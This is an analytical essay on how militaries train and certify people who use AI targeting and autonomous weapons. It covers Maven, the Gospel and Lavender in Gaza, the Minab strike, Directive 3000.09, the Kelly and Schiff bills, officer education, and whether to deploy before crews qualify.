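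CBS News gives no figures on Maven's errors, how often staff rejected its suggestions or what they checked before approving a target. These would be easier to record in an exercise than in a war, because the organisers place the targets and know what they are. More than a dozen companies competing for contracts attended the exercise to show their products and hear from soldiers. Although they had good reason to learn about faults, they had little incentive to publicise them.

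The human approval is poor evidence of calibrated trust, since the staff may have been required to include it. One officer told CBS News that he would never be comfortable delegating his decisions to a computer, but that attitude does not show how closely he would read the fiftieth request of the day. Better evidence comes from the 18th Airborne, where operators switched off Maven algorithms that had become less accurate.

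Soldiers at African Lion also practised breaching enemy defences with robots. An operator chose a destination on a laptop, and an armed vehicle navigated there on its own. A person fired its machine gun remotely. First Lieutenant Vincent Gasparri estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 people in one exercise. Instructors designing a course for these operators would also need to know how often the vehicles got stuck and how quickly someone noticed.

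### What the services want before they rely on AI agents

The Air Force now plans to use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with these agents, according to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026). However, their comfort is the wrong measure of success if an agent is not trustworthy.

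AI use also depends on permission, so it isn't a reliable measure of trust. The War Zone reported in 2025 that fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's three million personnel used some form of AI in their work. Some of the others may have distrusted it, but some may have had no approved tool or no task that called for one. When a service grants permission, use will rise even if trust hasn't changed.

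In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026), the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says that staff watch its AI agents daily and weekly and then decide what to let them do alone. This gives staff direct experience of the agents' work before they stop supervising it, but a short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability. Eubank also describes the agents as learning and growing, so some of those successes may have come from earlier versions of the agents.

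### Gaza: how long did people check?

Reports from the war in Gaza focus on two Israeli systems. The Gospel proposes targets such as tunnels and rockets, and Lavender scores Palestinians by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Israel disputes the best-known claim, an Israeli officer's account of approvals that took 20 seconds.

A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished 14 months into the war, found instead that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on every one. The military called claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark", and said that the tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate.

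The Post's range casts doubt on whether 20 seconds was the usual approval time, but it does not rule out approvals that quick. One Post source said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which someone might well establish in 20 seconds. The two accounts may also describe different units or stages of approval, and neither shows how many targets received a short review and how many a longer one.

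Orders explain part of the reliance on Lavender in the Post's account. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm one of its predictions, but at the start of the war the requirement fell to one. An analyst who stopped after one was following the rule, whether or not they trusted the software. Training seems to have mattered too. A soldier told the Post that some soldiers in the Gaza division who were poorly trained in using the technology attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. This is one anonymous account, and those soldiers may also have been short of time or supervision.

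Workload is harder to judge. The military announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or roughly 440 a day since the war began. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day and only vetted those targets, they could have spent more than five person-hours on each. The real figure was certainly lower, because they also had other duties and proposals to reject. Still, a shortage of people was probably not the whole reason for very short checks. Pressure to produce targets quickly, and the way commanders divided the work, could have left some analysts with far less time than the average.

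Former officials told the Post that the intelligence reports senior commanders received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from people. Training could not have solved this problem. Personnel in the Israeli replica experiment treated AI findings with extra caution, but commanders cannot do so if they don't know which findings came from AI, however well they understand the software.

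It is also unclear how often the software was wrong. An internal audit found one language-processing program less accurate than a human officer would have been. Facial recognition seemed to match people correctly with photographs of Hamas members, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed those people were still active. If they were not, a strike could be a mistake even when the software had identified the right person. The Post's sources spoke anonymously because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel, so outsiders cannot easily test what they said. The military has the records, but it also has an interest in how the public sees the war.

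### Iran and the Minab school

War on the Rocks' account of Maven's use in the 2026 war with Iran establishes that AI had a part in targeting, but not which strikes began with a recommendation from the software or how carefully people examined those recommendations. According to CBS News, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on 30 April that AI would not make lethal decisions, but he did not directly answer whether that would always be true.

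A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has become part of the debate about AI targeting, and Military Times has described it as a shadow over the Pentagon's plans. The strike's connection to AI remains unproven. That reporting does not show that AI selected the school or that an operator accepted a wrong identification, so the strike cannot serve as an example of automation bias.

Several different mistakes could lead to a strike on a school. A language model might summarise outdated intelligence as if it were current, or an image classifier might mislabel a building. Better training in checking software would directly address both of these mistakes. It would do little if someone had left an old entry on a target list without any help from AI and everyone believed the list. An analyst might also overlook a correct warning because a deadline was close, and preventing that might require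 a later deadline rather than more training.

To tell these apart, investigators would need to know what the software displayed at the time, which version was running, what evidence people opened and how long they had. Witnesses at the September 2026 hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions. Investigators also need more than a record of the approval, which shows only that somebody gave it.

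## What rules require and what courses teach

American policy requires the armed services to certify that operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have had training. It does not specify how well they must perform, and it may not cover the staff who use targeting software. The best-publicised military courses on AI reach staff officers, but they mostly cover AI in general rather than the faults of the system an officer will use next.

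### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. For both kinds, each service must certify that it has trained operators in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics, so that they can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

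Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that developers have shown that the training, interface and doctrine allow people to exercise this judgement. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a test of training, and it specifies no exercise, pass mark or number of crews. A service could arguably satisfy the wording with a trial in which crews meet wrong labels without warning and still have to accept the correct ones, or with the kind of certification that Patriot soldiers compared to a learner's permit.

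One exemption from the senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks by missiles and similar threats. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit that description, although crews using them have shot down friendly aircraft. Under the directive, the service that runs the training course for such weapons also certifies the people who took it.

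A directive binds the department but is not a law, so the department can rewrite it. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, including its check on training. The waiver clause does not mention the services' separate duty to certify operators, so on a literal reading that duty applies even in an emergency.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum's provisions include personal accountability for commanders at every level, according to Small Wars Journal. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would protect Americans and allies from harm caused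 by a "compressed" revision. The revision was due in early September and could change any of the 2023 wording.

### Staff who use targeting software

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system. An analyst who reviews Maven's marks on an image may operate neither. It is unclear whether the directive covers such analysts, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying potential targets, pointing them out to operators and ranking them. Under the directive, somebody has to certify Maven's users if the Pentagon's lawyers treat it as part of a weapon, but not if they treat it as an information system.

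CSIS discusses treating the whole software-run chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition and changes to doctrine, tactics and training. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) also object to the narrow focus on autonomous weapons. They argue that people wrongly regard decision-support software as harmless because a human makes the final choice, when the software can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. If they are right, analysts who propose targets need to qualify as much as the crews who fire on those targets.

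The analyst's job may also change. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, and Bloomberg reviewed the text for NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors them. The analyst would then be doing supervisory control, which Hawley thinks people do very poorly. Practice in examining requests before sending them up the chain would not prepare an analyst to notice and stop an action already under way.

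The doctrine acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, so the new chapter describes a possible future rather than analysts' current practice.

A 2021 Pentagon memo on responsible AI covers more systems than the directive but has less force. Alissa Czyz, who directed an audit for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, noted that it is only a memo, not a department instruction. The memo's six tenets include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said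 their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and six had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

The last answer matters most for training, because instructors cannot tell crews that a system has got worse if nobody measures how it performs in the field. Ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to show how common the problem is among the other 290 or so. But the officials also said they needed more access to people who knew the guidelines. The office that helps manage education on the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and KJZZ reports that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

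### Commitments between states

International commitments cover more people but are less binding. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes the declaration as urging states to train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use. That clearly includes the Maven analyst and the commander. The training should teach them enough about a system's capabilities and limits to make judgements that fit the context, and should "mitigate the risk of automation bias."

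"Mitigate" is a realistic aim, since a short explanation reduced automation bias among Skitka's students but did not eliminate it. However, the provision does not mention the opposite error of rejecting correct recommendations, so a state could claim to have reduced automation bias with a course that made operators reject many of them. The declaration is also a political commitment, so a state that ignores it breaks no law.

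A United Nations group of governmental experts has been drafting a text on lethal autonomous weapons. The provisional version of May 2025 would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias." Those measures could include training, but a state could also change the display or add staff. Detecting the bias may be the most demanding part, because a military would have to record how often its operators accept wrong output.

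States agreed in September 2026 on basic elements of a definition of these weapons, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. Governments then had to consider, at a review conference in Geneva that November, whether existing laws of armed conflict are enough or new international restrictions are needed.

Such restrictions might not cover decision-support software. Outlook India cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, which notes that a system using AI only for navigation or intelligence analysis is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. Some weapons are hard to classify. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. A New York Times investigation found that human operators directed the drone towards the station and that AI then selected the target, apparently propane tanks. To control such a weapon, operators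 have to be able to predict which object the software will choose, as well as know how to fly it.

### What the rules require after an update

Directive 3000.09 addresses software changes mainly by requiring tests of the machine. After a weapon's first operational test, evaluators must check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features, and identify any new operating states. They may then have to test the behaviour of each new state. The services must also monitor whether a change in design or surroundings calls for more testing. For AI-enabled systems, the directive also requires a demonstration that developers can reprogram them quickly with new data. It has no comparable requirement to retrain or retest operators, only a "periodic" review of their training, with no fixed interval.

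If a service reviewed a course once a year and the software changed every 90 days, the course could end up four releases behind. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms can trigger a new senior review, but small changes can add up without triggering one. Suppose each release misclassifies 3 percent of the images that the previous version got right. After four releases, about 11 percent of the images that the original version got right would have been misclassified by at least one later version.

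Two bills introduced in the US Senate in June 2026 would go further. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require continuous retraining tied to software updates and system changes. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require a quarterly review of training, with operators and commanders taking part. This would roughly match Maven's 90-day cycle in the 18th Airborne, but reviewing a course does not show whether its graduates can still do the job.

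| Text | Legal force | Demand on training | How to test it | After the system changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the Pentagon, which can revise it | Certify operators, and ensure that they and their commanders understand the system's limits | Senior officials verify a demonstration for some weapons | Retest the weapon, and review training periodically |
| Political Declaration, training provision (2023) | Political commitment | Train those who use or approve the use of military AI, and reduce automation bias | No method given | No retraining duty |
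| UN experts' provisional clause on automation bias (May 2025) | Draft | Take measures against automation bias, which could include training | No method given | No retraining duty |
| Kelly's bill (2026) | Not law | Certify people in working with machines, with separate tracks for operators, commanders and supervisors | Regular assessments of manual skills | Retrain continuously |
| Schiff's bill (2026) | Not law | Teach the system's limits, and require users to analyse its output | No method given | Review training quarterly |

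Kelly's bill is the most specific of these texts. It would require regular tests of operators on identifying targets, assessing threats and following engagement procedures by hand. Operators would also have to practise without satellite navigation, under electronic attack and with poor communications, and the Army would include autonomous systems in its large exercises at combat training centres.

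Those manual tests would show whether operators can cope without the system, but not whether they can tell its good output from its bad. The certificate in "human-machine teaming" might cover that skill, but the bill does not define the term. The Pentagon's operational test office would be required to publish standards within 18 months, including standards for how well people and machines perform together. Those could define the term if the office has the staff to write them.

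Under the bill, operators could report doubts about a system's reliability without fear of reprisal. A central repository modelled on aviation safety reporting would collect failures and near misses, and the Pentagon would have to pass on the lessons to improve training. This might help prevent a repeat of the Patriot case, in which test findings about wrong labels never reached the training courses.

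The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put substantial parts of Kelly's bill into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. The committee also wanted the incident repository. The article does not mention whether the committee kept the retraining requirement. It notes that the operational test office, which would check these weapons, faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

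### What officers learn about AI

West Point teaches every cadet about AI, including those who study English or politics. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes the academy's description of a pathway that leads from basic concepts to applied expertise and teaches cadets to work with AI tools responsibly. The academy's theme for 2024–25, "The Human and the Machine," concerned how officers should lead on a battlefield with autonomous systems, AI and cyber weapons.

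The academy says it aims to help cadets learn, solve problems and think critically. Those skills could be useful in almost any post, but the aim does not tie the teaching to a particular targeting system or weapon. The experiment with 236 cadets did not evaluate the pathway, because it did not compare them with cadets who had not taken it.

Mid-career officers get some practice in checking AI output. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise at the college in which student staff groups met to review and validate an AI's forecast of how the enemy would react. Such an exercise is closer to the work of a real headquarters than a lecture is, because officers have to discuss the output and decide what to do with it.

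However, a forecast of an enemy's reaction can't be checked against a known correct answer. Even if eight officers agree that a forecast is plausible, they may all have overlooked the same false assumption. An instructor could make the exercise a better test by planting definite errors, such as a tank battalion crossing a river where there is no bridge, and counting how many the students catch and how many sound parts of the forecast they reject. The students would then see the system go wrong and learn how well they had judged its output.

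Yandura (2025), in *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education*, describes preparations for an AI module at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, which trains planners. One student presented a plan for using AI at a practical exercise away from the school. Making such a plan requires an officer to decide which tasks to give to the software, as future commanders will have to do for their staffs.

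Other teaching is closer to an introductory computing course. Slides from Army University (2024) list what an AI-literate person should be able to do, including describing the steps of machine learning, how computers represent the world and the main ethical issues. They also cover how different sensors support different kinds of reasoning, which could help an analyst choose an independent source to check a label. The Army's intelligence school has worked with researchers on a primer in AI, machine learning and data science for its advanced warrant officer course. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes a measure to improve the workforce's cybersecurity skills by adding AI content to mandatory training. A short compulsory lesson can reach everyone in the department but cannot cover the particular software each person uses.

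### Literacy and practice on a particular system

Updates do not make general knowledge of AI obsolete. An officer who understands how a classifier learns from examples can work out that one trained on summer images may fail in snow, and can apply the same reasoning to the next version or to another company's product. But the officer cannot deduce that the current version confuses fuel trucks with launchers, or that opening the second sensor's image takes 40 seconds on a busy network. People learn such things from test results and using the system.

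A commander who has to question a contractor or set rules for a targeting cell may get more from general AI literacy than a console operator, who has to practise on the console. F-16 pilots get similar practice when they trigger the ground-collision system's recovery themselves. Patriot courses also teach a particular system, and since 2003 they have included cases in which it was wrong. Detailed public syllabuses for Maven's users, or for units with autonomous drones, are hard to find.

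Of the skills the job requires, according to task analyses, the publicised courses for officers do most to teach a general understanding of AI's limits and how to question its output in discussion. They seem to do much less for skills that depend on time and on a crew, such as watching a quiet screen for hours, noticing a target the software has missed, taking over halfway through a task or reporting a fault to the next watch. A seminar can explain why these are hard but gives people little chance to practise them. No published study appears to compare how graduates of these courses use AI output with how similar officers who haven't taken them do.

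Teachers disagree about how far students should use AI in ordinary coursework. James Lacey of Marine Corps University wants military colleges to embrace it fully. According to a summary in War on the Rocks, he argues that AI can improve critical thinking by challenging students' assumptions and offering other points of view. An article in Small Wars Journal similarly argues that colleges that neglect AI may produce leaders poorly prepared for future wars, but it adds that teachers must become AI-literate first.

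Experience can change someone's opinion of AI. In War on the Rocks, one teacher recounts that ChatGPT seemed interesting but probably no great change after an hour of use, and that ten hours were convincing evidence that it mattered a great deal. Using ChatGPT for longer evidently taught the teacher what it could do, but would teach much less about its errors unless someone checked the answers.

Devine and Graham (2026), in *Change or Just Cheating?*, warn that cheating with AI is becoming pervasive in military education. Besides being unfair, this makes grades less informative. If a chatbot largely wrote an officer's essay on air defence, a good mark does not show that the officer could spot a chatbot's mistakes on the subject. Colleges could let students use AI for much of their work and still examine them without it, ideally by asking them to find the errors in an AI's answer. That would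 test both their knowledge of the subject and their ability to use it to check AI output.

### Learning by use or qualifying first

The Pentagon's leaders want AI in wide use soon. The aim of a January 2026 memo was to make the department an "AI-first" force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, so delays in providing defences against them put soldiers in danger.

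Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone weapons in a memo signed on 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials are to issue interim approvals so that operators can start before the longer-term paperwork is finished.

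Suppose a base faces ten drone attacks a month and its existing weapons stop four. A new AI-enabled system would stop seven with crews who have had only a briefing, or eight with crews who have passed a month-long course. Keeping the system in storage during the course would let through three more attacks than using it with briefed crews. The base should therefore use the system at once, unless the briefed crews' mistakes, such as firing on a friendly helicopter, would do more harm in that month than three drone attacks.

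The same calculation can favour waiting. A headquarters that can already find enough targets by hand loses little by waiting a month to use new targeting software, while one wrong strike could kill dozens of civilians. Learning by use works better for some jobs than others. A counter-drone crew usually sees at once whether it has stopped the drone, but a targeting analyst often gets no such feedback. Neither is likely to learn about rare failures from a few weeks of ordinary use. A single Pentagon-wide rule about pace would therefore suit some systems badly.

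The history of the Patriot missile system supports those who want qualification first. American crews met faults in combat that they had never practised handling, whereas Israel took operators off alert duty if they failed periodic tests. Dorsey and Bo add a legal reason for caution. Attackers must take precautions to protect civilians, and those precautions depend on human oversight, which speed, system errors and cognitive bias can all weaken.

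The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Hegseth's memo counts a delivery as a success only when operators can use the system lawfully and safely, which it says depends partly on training. The Senate committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI but also requires human judgement. The two sides disagree mainly about what crews may do before they complete their training.

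Hegseth's memo tells officials to accept another service's test results for the same equipment used in the same way, which saves the time of repeating the tests. That is reasonable for hardware, because a sensor that works for the Army should work for the Marines in the same conditions. But Marine crews still have to learn to use the sensor, even if Army crews already know how. ExecutiveGov describes deadlines for approvals and legal reviews but mentions none for completing training, so a unit could have permission to use a system well before its crews are ready.

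Interim approvals could deal with this, and the memo already allows approvals that expire or carry conditions. The Pentagon could let a newly briefed crew use a system under close supervision, or in a mode where a human orders each shot. It could then make renewal depend on a test of how well the crew handles both correct and faulty output. Soldiers would get the new system's protection early, and a crew that failed the test would have to stop using the system until it passed.
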